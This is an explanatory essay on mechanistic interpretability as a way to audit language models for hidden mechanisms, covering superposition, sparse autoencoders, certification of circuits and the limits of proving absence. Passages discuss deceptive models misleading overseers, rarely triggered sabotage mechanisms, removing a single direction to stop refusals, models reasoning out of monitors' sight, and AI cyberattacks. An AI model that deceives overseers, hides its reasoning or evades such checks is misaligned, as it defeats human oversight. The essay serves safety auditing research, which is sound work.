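# Ruling out hidden mechanisms in a neural network and measuring what interpretability leaves unexplained

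## What interpretability tools explain and what they leave over

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Training adjusts these numbers until the network performs well, so there is no human-written source code that explains what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to reverse engineer a network, which is to break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. Every tool built for this explains only part of the network. The unexplained part may be harmless, but it may also contain a mechanism that changes what the network does on some inputs, and an auditor who trusts the explanation would then pass a network that should have failed.

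### Activations and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Attention layers move information between token positions. They alternate with MLP layers, which contain units called neurons and transform the vector at each position separately.

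A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After L layers it is

x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

where e is the token's starting vector and each o is the output of one layer. The stream does no processing of its own. It is the channel through which layers communicate, and anything a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so the product of an early layer can sit unused for a long stretch before something picks it up.

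The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one.

### Superposition

The obvious way to interpret a network is to work out what each neuron responds to, and this sometimes works in image networks. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah (2023) shows neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, dog heads and cars. This works much less often in language models, where a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer.

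The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. A feature here is a direction in activation space that tends to be active when some recognisable thing is present, such as a mention of a particular city. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to check. They trained the networks to reconstruct artificial features after passing them through a narrow layer. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but kept all five when each was rarely active.

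Five features can fit in two dimensions if each is assigned an arrow of length 1 and the arrows are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The reading for a feature is how far the activation points along its arrow. If only feature 1 is active, the reading is 1 on arrow 1, 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two far arrows. The network's last step turns negative values into zero, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31 readings. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the reading is 0.62 on arrow 2 but only 0.19 on arrows 1 and 3, so the strongest reading is for a feature that is absent. Superposition helps only when such collisions are rare, which is why it occurs when features are sparse.

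Features of language can be very sparse. Chris Olah guesses that his own name appears perhaps once in a hundred million or a billion tokens, yet language models recognise it. It is harder to establish whether real networks behave like the toy ones, because nobody knows a real network's true features beforehand. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the tidy geometry would.

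### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need to find those directions. They do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the best-known large example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

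The first half of the SAE takes an activation x and gives each feature i a strength

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. The second half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds everything up:

SAE(x) = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following as small as possible, on average over many activations:

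‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises every active feature, with a weight set by λ, and pushes most feature strengths to exactly zero. In the Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average.

People, or other language models, then read the passages on which a feature is most active and propose a label. One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When Templeton and colleagues set this feature to ten times its highest natural value, Sonnet began to write as though it were the bridge. That is decent evidence that the label describes what the feature does, rather than a coincidence in the text. Most features also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer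 had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

The copy is never perfect, and what it misses has a simple expression:

x = SAE(x) + error(x)

This equation is always true because the error is defined as whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the bridge experiment, Templeton and colleagues steered the model by changing one feature inside SAE(x). They left error(x) unchanged and ran the rest of the network on the sum, which still included the part of x that the SAE did not explain.

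The error term can include features missing from the dictionary. It can also include shrinkage, which occurs because the penalty on feature strengths makes the SAE underestimate even the features it has found. Structure that isn't a sum of straight directions, such as a curved surface of related values, could also contribute. Reconstructing the network's activations doesn't amount to understanding them, because a feature that nobody can describe can improve the reconstruction without explaining anything. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how sentence form can undermine safety training, points out that learned features aren't guaranteed to be interpretable.

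### Circuits and ablation

Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is a subset of the network's components claimed to carry out a particular task. Olah's example is the car detector in InceptionV1, which draws on a window detector for the upper part of the image patch and a wheel detector for the lower part. The strengths of those connections determine how the network recognizes a car.

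To test such a claim researchers use ablation: they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with an uninformative value such as its average, and see what changes. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues supply a case simple enough to do in one's head. They trained a small network to compute absolute values, and with enough neurons to spare it used two for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

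One neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. With the second neuron held at zero, the network still returns 3 when given 3, but returns 0 when given −3. The changed output for −3 shows what the neuron does. An auditor who tested only positive numbers would see no change and wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing.

### Three kinds of remainder

The part of an activation that the SAE does not reconstruct is the easiest remainder to obtain. Anyone with access to the network can compute it exactly for any token and measure its size. Researchers who diagram how the network produced a particular output can include this remainder as a separate node, called an error node.

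An explanation can also leave out components of a circuit, even if it perfectly describes every part it mentions. A "circuit" for absolute value that lists only the first neuron has this fault, and so does any account of Sonnet drawn from one layer, on a much larger scale. Templeton and colleagues suspect that networks often spread a feature across several layers, since nothing in training particularly favors keeping it in one. An SAE in the middle of the network receives the sum of everything the earlier layers wrote, which helps, but it can't capture what the later layers contribute.

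Nearly all possible inputs also remain unexamined, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. The unexamined inputs can include ordinary use. Anthropic trained the Sonnet dictionaries on text that included no images and no examples of the dialogue format in which people talk to Claude. Many features still responded sensibly to both, which is encouraging, but this is evidence only about the features that the SAEs found. It can't reveal which others a dictionary trained on dialogue would have contained. The gap is larger for tools that explain one output at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) note in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that such an explanation covers a specific example, and that reasoning about the model in general requires first dealing with connections that exist only as a by-product of superposition.

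Progress on one of these does little to advance the others. Even if an SAE reconstructed every activation in its test text without error, untested inputs would remain unexamined, and the SAE would not identify which components belong to any circuit.

### The hope of listing every feature

Safety researchers would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive its users in any situation. Testing can't establish this because it covers only some situations. One proposal is to check the model's features instead. If everything the network computes, on any input, consists of features acting on features, then an auditor with the complete list of features, which is long but finite, could check them one by one. The result would hold even for inputs that nobody had tried.

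Elhage and colleagues set out this argument in 2022. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) credits them with the idea, calls it *enumerative safety*, and describes it as an "ambitious dream". Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the simplest version, in which the auditor looks for a deception feature and finds none, won't work. A model that understands the world will have some representation of deception, if only because its training data includes novels. The useful claim is that no deception feature takes part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its user. To support that claim, the auditor needs the complete list of features and a good deal of knowledge about how they connect.

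Superposition is the main obstacle. If feature directions were at right angles, one could find a feature, subtract its direction from the activations, and repeat until nothing remained. But if five feature directions overlap in a plane, subtracting the first projects the other four onto a single line, so one can't remove the features one at a time and know when to stop.

A less discussed difficulty is that finding "all the features" requires a definition of a feature, and there isn't a settled one. In the 2023 talk, Olah admitted to lacking a compelling definition and favoured something like "fundamental unit of the network's computation" over anything that depends on human concepts. That seems right for safety, since a dangerous feature need not match any human concept, but it makes completeness harder to check. Olah also asked how anyone could rule out a feature that activates very rarely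 but completely changes the network's behaviour when it does. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal essay from a few months later, calls the whole scheme "vague" and "highly speculative" but still treats it as the field's guiding goal.

### How incomplete the Sonnet dictionary was

*Scaling Monosemanticity* was the first serious look at how far researchers were from a complete list of a production model's features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. This result dates from May 2024 and describes a model that Anthropic has since replaced, so it doesn't show how well current tools perform.

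Common concepts were much more likely than rare ones to have a feature in the dictionary. Chemical elements that come up often in the training text nearly always had one, while obscure elements usually didn't. As a rough rule, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of features that ever activate. About 65% of the 34 million features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary roughly eighty times larger to have an even chance. This is a problem for auditors, because a mechanism that someone has hidden, or that testing has missed, is likely to activate rarely and so would be among the last to get a feature.

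The borough figure overstates the gap in one respect, because a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of others, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Templeton and colleagues still thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in the one layer they studied. Covering every layer with the same method would have taken more computing power than training Sonnet. They had no estimate of the total number of features and no way to tell whether a list was complete.

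Two months later, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah called the missing features "dark matter." Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity but can't see it. Similarly, researchers have good reason to think the features exist, based on what the model can do, but have no tool that shows them. The comparison fits less well if it suggests that all the unexplained material is of one kind, since some of it comes from shrinkage alone.

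### Whether anything is hidden, and how much the remainder does

The size of the remainder can be a poor measure of the danger. If an SAE found every feature but rebuilt each at half its true strength, a quarter of the variance in the activations (their total spread) would go unexplained. The network would probably run badly on the rebuilt activations, even though nothing was hidden. A dangerous mechanism, on the other hand, could leave almost no remainder. Suppose a direction is active on only one token in a billion and makes the model sabotage its work when it is. Even if its squared length, when active, were a hundred times that of a typical activation, it would add only one part in ten million to the average squared length, so an SAE could miss it entirely and still score almost perfectly.

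An auditor has two questions to answer. The first is how much the unexplained part contributes to the network's behavior, which researchers can measure on whatever inputs they choose. The second is whether anything is hidden. The claim that nothing is hidden covers every input the network could ever receive, so a single counterexample disproves it.

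## Stating the claim that nothing is hidden

An auditor who says "these three attention heads are enough to produce the answer" is making an existential claim about a circuit. It is true if at least one set of heads can produce the answer, and the auditor can prove it by pointing to the set, which logicians call a witness. The claim that no other mechanism in the network could produce the answer is universal. No single example can establish it, because it is true only if every alternative fails. The claim that nothing is hidden is also universal, and it covers every input as well as every mechanism.

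He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how much experimental work it takes to establish each sort of claim. Their main experiment on language models uses pairs of prompts. One prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". In the other, the donor prompt, Mary is the repeated name and the right next word is "John". The researchers run the model on the first prompt, but at the last token they replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those from the donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers "John".

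Write μ(S) for the success rate of a set of heads S over many such pairs. He and colleagues count a set as sufficient if μ(S) exceeds a threshold τ, for instance 0.9. The two sorts of claim are then

some set S of at most k heads has μ(S) > τ

every set S of fewer than k heads has μ(S) ≤ τ

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has only 144 attention heads, so every head and every pair of heads could be tested. None of the heads or the 10,296 pairs was sufficient on its own. The best set of three succeeded on 90.5% of prompt pairs. Five other models had the same architecture and differed from one another only in the random seed used in training. Each had exactly one sufficient pair of heads, and the pair was different in every model. All six models got the task right at least 98.9% of the time, so you can learn very little from a model's accuracy about which circuit it uses.

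### What it takes to certify a claim

Even a small model has too many possible prompts to test exhaustively, so an auditor normally works from samples. He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for when to stop the experiment and assert the claim. The auditor may stop after any trial, but the probability of asserting the claim wrongly must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. With α = 0.05, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of certifying a false claim, even if they keep collecting data indefinitely.

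Whether such a rule can ever assert a true claim depends on the rivals. Call the true mechanism θ, and call θ′ a rival if the claim would be false of it. Each experiment a produces outcomes with certain probabilities under θ and perhaps different ones under θ′. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how fast the outcomes tell the two apart. It is the average amount that one trial adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of θ. The information distance is

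D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σ w(a) · KL(P_θ(a) ‖ P_θ′(a))

where P(a) stands for the outcome probabilities in experiment a and w(a) for the share of trials spent on it. The minimum is there because the auditor has to beat the rival that looks most like the truth, and the maximum because the auditor may choose the best mix of experiments for doing so.

He and colleagues prove that an auditor can certify a claim exactly when D* is above zero, and that a certificate sure to succeed then needs, on average, at least

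log(1/α) / D*

trials. The reasoning is close to bookkeeping. To be wrong no more than 5% of the time, the auditor needs odds of about 20 to 1 against the nearest rival, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If D* is 0.01, each trial adds about 0.01, so it takes about 300 trials to get there. If D* is 0.0001, it takes 30,000.

D* is about 0.01 when a set of heads succeeds 94% of the time and the threshold is 90%. Almost exactly this case arose when He and colleagues certified a set of heads on the names task in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The set succeeded on 94.0% of fresh prompt pairs, and certifying it took 532 interventions.

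The number of interventions needed to certify a claim grows with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap quadruples the number. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads clear the threshold by half a percentage point, and the median certificate took 93,916 interventions. In one of the reseeded models, the best pair succeeded 96.3% of the time, and the median was 528. Both claims are true, but an auditor could not have told from the models' behaviour that one would take about 180 times as many interventions to certify as the other.

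The usual, simpler practice is to test the candidate sets on a batch of prompts and report any that clear the threshold. With hundreds of candidates, some clear it by luck. This practice produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates produced no such claim in 3,600 attempts.

### When more data cannot help

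D* is zero if some rival would give the same outcomes as the true mechanism in every experiment the auditor runs. For example, if the auditor tests the absolute-value network only on positive numbers, a rival network whose second neuron multiplied its output by a thousand would return the same answers. Every KL in the formula is then zero, however many positive numbers the auditor tests. He and colleagues show that in such a case a valid certificate asserts the claim with probability at most α, the same limit that applies when the claim is false.

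The same thing can happen inside a network if the auditor neither records a unit nor intervenes on it. He and colleagues demonstrate this with networks of four on–off units, in which each unit's next state indicates, with some errors, whether an odd number of the other three are on. The auditor sets the starting state, lets the network update once, and reads three of the units. The fourth unit's error rate doesn't affect these readings, even if its output is random, because each unit updates separately, based on the previous state.

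Integrated information measures how much a system loses when it is cut into parts, and one theory of consciousness identifies it with experience. Networks whose integrated information differed by 1.13 bits gave identical readings. The largest possible value for four units is 1.21 bits, so the readings rule out very little, and collecting more of them would not help.

Better access solves this problem. If the auditor waits for a second update before reading, the hidden unit has time to influence the other three, and the auditor can measure its reliability. Waiting isn't enough in a five-unit network with two hidden units. If each unit has a fidelity between 0 (it ignores its inputs) and 1 (it is perfect), only the product of the two hidden fidelities affects the recorded units. Fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 therefore look the same as 0.5 and 0.64, however long the recording runs. The auditor can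 tell these pairs apart by setting one of the hidden units by hand.

Behavioural tests can miss differences in internal structure in this way. He and colleagues built a network with feedback loops and a chain without any, designed so that the output two steps after an input had the same probabilities in both. Repeating that test would never tell an auditor which one they had. If they also read one internal unit, they would reach odds of 20 to 1 on which it was in about 17 trials.

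Hidden units can be a problem in language models as well as in neuroscience, even though anyone who holds a model's weights can record any unit. An auditor who reads only the features in an SAE's dictionary in effect leaves the rest unrecorded. If a missing feature never affects the recorded ones on the prompts the auditor tries, and never changes the output either, its D* is zero for the same reason.

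### Certifying circuits in seven language models

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models did the task about names, recalled the capital of a country, and answered multiple-choice questions. Not every model did every task, so there were 16 combinations of model and task. For each combination, a search proposed small sets of heads and a pilot run estimated their success rates. Before running the certificate on new prompts, the researchers wrote down each claim, its candidate sets and the expected amount of computation.

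They certified 220 of 223 claims that at most k heads suffice, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of these, the number of interventions fell inside the range they had written down beforehand, which was meant to cover 80%. Every certified set also cleared its threshold on a separate sample, although each certificate has its own 5% chance of error and one might therefore expect eleven of the 220 to be wrong in the worst case.

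Some of these sets came from classes containing up to 10²⁶ sets of heads. The search was for one set that worked, and it did not rule out the others. A certificate still has to correct for the search, because a long enough search will turn up something that looks good by chance, but the correction can depend on how early the successful candidate came up. He and colleagues gave the j-th candidate a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)). The third candidate has a weight of 1/12, so it needs odds of 240 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, which raises the required logarithm of the odds from 3 to about 5.5. Spreading the weight evenly over 10²⁶ sets would have raised it to about 63.

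The method also worked on a safety mechanism. Earlier research had suggested that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in the residual stream. In the five models that refused most such requests, He and colleagues needed 120 to 200 live queries to certify that removing one direction stops the model's refusals on more than 90% of them. On a set of 572 harmful requests, the five models originally had refusal rates between 65% and 91%. After the removal, none of them refused more than 1.4%. So few queries were enough because the claim needed only one witness.

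### What it costs to exclude the alternatives

The universal claims took many more interventions in total, although each exclusion took only a few. A head that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to dismiss it. Many of the audits used exactly two interventions per head or pair. The auditor doesn't need a stricter standard for a longer list, because if "no pair suffices" is false, some pair does suffice, and the auditor can certify the claim only by mistakenly dismissing that pair.

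He and colleagues certified all 118 claims of this kind that they tested. Excluding every head individually in a model took about a thousand interventions, and excluding every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Larger sets are much harder to exclude because there are many more of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 336 heads. The first two rows below give the number of interventions He and colleagues used on the names task, and the other rows assume the same rate of two interventions per set.

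| Heads in each set | Number of sets | Interventions to exclude them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 672 |
| 2 | 56,280 | 112,560 |
| 3 | 6.3 million | 12.5 million |
| 4 | 522 million | 1 billion |
| 10 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ | about 9 × 10¹⁸ |

For this model and task, He and colleagues showed that a set of five heads suffices and that no set of two does. They did not determine whether three or four would be enough. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower bounds were equal, which gave the exact size of the smallest circuit. To recall capitals, for example, the same Qwen model needs exactly two heads, while the Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters need exactly three.

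An auditor who tests a large set of heads and sees it fail cannot dismiss all its subsets, because heads can counteract one another and a smaller set may succeed. Testing the large set would be enough if adding heads could never lower a set's success rate.

Even the exact results cover only attention heads at the last token. Showing that no pair of these heads suffices does not rule out that a single MLP layer does, or that heads at earlier tokens perform the computation. A certified circuit can also have a duplicate elsewhere in the network, since two different sets of components can both be sufficient.

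A more basic limitation for finding hidden mechanisms is that He and colleagues knew what they were looking for. They had a task, a right answer and a donor prompt that should change that answer. An auditor searching for a mechanism that nobody has described doesn't know which output to score.

### Rare triggers

Certificates built on sampled prompts also hold only for the kind of prompt that the auditor drew. Suppose a mechanism activates on a fraction p of prompts, and an auditor tests n prompts at random and finds nothing wrong. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test fails to rule out with 95% confidence:

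(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 clean prompts, the mechanism could still activate on 3 prompts in every 100,000. At that rate, a billion uses of the model would produce 30,000 activations. To bring that number down to one, the auditor would need about three billion clean prompts.

This is the formula log(1/α)/D* in another form. Suppose the true rate is zero and the auditor wants to certify that it is below p. The nearest rival has a rate of exactly p, so D* is −ln(1 − p), or about p when p is small. The number of prompts needed is then about 3/p. If the auditor wants to certify that the rate is exactly zero, the rivals include rates arbitrarily close to zero, so D* is zero and no number of clean prompts is enough.

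The 3/n rule assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that the auditor would notice the bad behaviour. An adversary can break the first assumption. If a mechanism is triggered by a particular string of ten tokens, random testing will almost certainly never produce that string. Someone who knows it can type it as often as they like, so the 30,000 activations are no longer an upper limit.

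An auditor who could see a mechanism in the weights wouldn't have to wait for an input that triggers it. But seeing one would still show only that at least one exists, and seeing none is informative only if the auditor knows how often the method misses mechanisms that are present. The auditor can estimate that miss rate on test networks with planted mechanisms, or try to avoid sampling altogether with proofs that cover all inputs.

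### Can interpretability be relied on to find deception?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards on powerful AI. The usual argument is that a capable, deceptive model could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking the computation that produced its words would be much harder. Some people go further than Amodei and call interpretability the only reliable route.

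Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once held both views but argued against them in May 2025. Nanda accepted that behaviour is poor evidence about a sophisticated deceiver, but thought people were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things because of superposition and because their reconstructions always contain some error. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of messy heuristics that each matter in only a few cases. Proving an absence is very hard, since an auditor who finds no deception circuit may have overlooked one, and it isn't clear whether understanding 99% of a network, or even 99.99%, would be enough.

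Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to reach that level without a breakthrough. He recommended combining many imperfect methods, and thought interpretability would be a valuable one because it tends to fail in different places from behavioural tests.

The resource requirements that He and colleagues measured mostly support Nanda on the narrow question of proving absence. Their largest exclusions covered pairs of heads on tasks they had chosen themselves. These measurements don't settle the broader disagreement, because a monitor that catches most deception could be very useful even if no one proves that it catches all of it. Some researchers also hope to avoid the universal claim by running only the part of a network that they understand, so that anything hidden in the rest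 has no effect.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Nanda's whole team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence on this thinking was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Proxy tasks give much quicker feedback than trying to understand a whole network. The drawback for an auditor is that a method can score well on a proxy task while most of the network remains unexplained.

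Nanda's 2025 argument came with the large caveat that great numbers of AI researchers might change its conclusion, for instance by inspecting every feature in an SAE in detail. Something a little like this happened in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire published an essay arguing that neural networks are much more legible than most researchers had thought. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) recounts how Cammarata reinterpreted a well-known neuron that responds to both fox faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of pointy things. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

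If this holds up, it removes some of the difficulty that superposition added to listing everything a network represents. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's view that superposition did not cause the muddled neurons in early models. He also quotes an estimate of roughly 90% for the larger Qwen3-32B. Mowshowitz considers the work an important advance but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

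An auditor can conclude less from this than the percentages suggest. Even if all 500 neurons in the sample had been clear, the 3/n rule would allow about 0.6% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or some 1,800, to be unclear. The Hindustan Times also reports Nanda's objection that neurons can act in combination. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a good label for each neuron doesn't show what all the pairs do.

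Anthropic's team has since moved in much the same direction as Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically tried to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but over the past year has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes watching for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

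One of Lindsey's reasons complicates Nanda's case for behavioural methods. In 2025 Nanda thought that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, would probably produce results more easily than interpretability. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these trends continue, auditors will depend more on looking inside models, whether or not the tools for doing so become highly reliable.

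The other main reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already misbehaved in ways that need explaining, such as cyberattacks on real people and systems. Investigators of such an incident have a great advantage over an auditor trying to show that a model has no hidden mechanisms. The investigators know a mechanism exists, because they have seen what it did, and they can stop looking when they find it.

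## Measuring how much of an activation is reconstructed

An auditor who has no incident to explain can still measure what a tool leaves over. The usual starting point is variance explained, which compares an SAE's copies of the activations at one layer with the originals:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − SAE(x)‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

Here m is the average activation, so the denominator is the total variance of the activations and the numerator is the average squared error. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that always returns m scores 0%. The unexplained fraction is 100% minus the score.

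Suppose a layer holds only two numbers per token, and four tokens have the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The average is (0, 0), and each activation's squared distance from it is 100 + 1 = 101. A tool that copies the first number and always returns zero for the second makes a squared error of 1 on every token, so its variance explained is 1 − 1/101, or 99%. If the sign of the second number determines whether the model answers yes or no, the reconstruction contains no information about the answer despite this high score.

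Scores for large models are often lower than this. Each of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). That leaves up to 35% unexplained, and the score doesn't show whether this is noise, missing features or something else.

### Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts

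In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to work out what the missing part of the activation consists of. They measured how well a linear formula could predict the SAE's error from the activation. The formula multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

A missing feature should leave an error that such a formula can predict. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction d, the error contains d multiplied by the feature's strength. The activation's component along d estimates that strength fairly well, provided other features overlap with d only a little. In the example with four tokens, the error is always zero followed by the activation's second number, so a linear formula predicts it perfectly. An error that occurred only when two particular features were active together would be much harder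 to predict with a linear formula.

Engels and colleagues took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, they dropped the first 200 from each passage, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each formula on 150,000 of these and tested it on the other 97,000. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, with SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

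They first fitted a formula that predicts the squared length of an activation's error from the activation itself. Its R², the share of the variance in squared length that the prediction accounts for, was between 70% and 95%, and was lowest in the first and last few layers. This is roughly what one would expect if the error were a sum of features that are either off or on at a fixed strength c. A feature that is on adds c² to the squared length. Since c² is c times the feature's strength, the total is a linear function of the strengths.

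Predicting the whole error vector, including its direction, is harder. R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and it fell as dictionaries grew wider or used more features per token. Writing the best linear prediction as Bx, where B is a grid of fitted weights, gives

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = x − SAE(x) − Bx

The nonlinear unexplained fraction is the average squared length of the nonlinear error divided by the total variance of the activations. If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and B predicts half of that, the nonlinear unexplained fraction is 15%.

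An SAE's error can be predictable even when no features are missing. If an SAE reconstructed every activation x as 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x, which a linear formula predicts perfectly. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short. But an error due only to shrinkage would point in the same direction as the activation, so their cosine similarity would be close to 1 (on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones). Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the linear error and the activation, so shrinkage explains only part of the linear error.

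### What remains as dictionaries grow

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, widening the dictionary while keeping the number of active features per token fixed reduced only the linear part of the unexplained fraction. The nonlinear part stayed about the same across dictionaries whose widths differed by orders of magnitude. In other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat as the dictionary widened.

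For layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total unexplained fraction:

0.186 + 2.708 / N^0.317

where N is the number of features in the dictionary. The curve gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. Getting within one percentage point of the floor would take about 47 million features, and no dictionary of this type would get below 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation beyond the widths that Engels and colleagues measured, and nobody has proved that it limits other methods. Larger dictionaries also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so an auditor who buys a wider dictionary should expect the same passages to remain the worst explained.

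If only the linear part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, that part presumably contains the features a larger dictionary would learn. To test this, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a dictionary of about 16,000 features. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error. Features from the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict where each feature was active from a written description of it.

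Both differences are in the expected direction but small, and more than half of even the linear error was unexplained. An auditor can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise on this evidence, especially since it affected the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. One benign explanation is that the SAE activates the wrong features, which could produce an error that no linear formula predicts. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the SAE's first half with a slower search for the best features. This reduced the total unexplained fraction by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, which counts against that explanation.

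Training on a narrower range of text is another way to find absent features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every level of sparsity, and less of their remaining error was linear. Both results are what one would expect if the general dictionaries lacked medical features that the specialised ones contained. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations. The Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text included one for "often" and another for "a" and "an".

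The drawback is that someone has to choose the domain in advance, which is hard when the mechanism is unknown. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on general text lacked features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them.

### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

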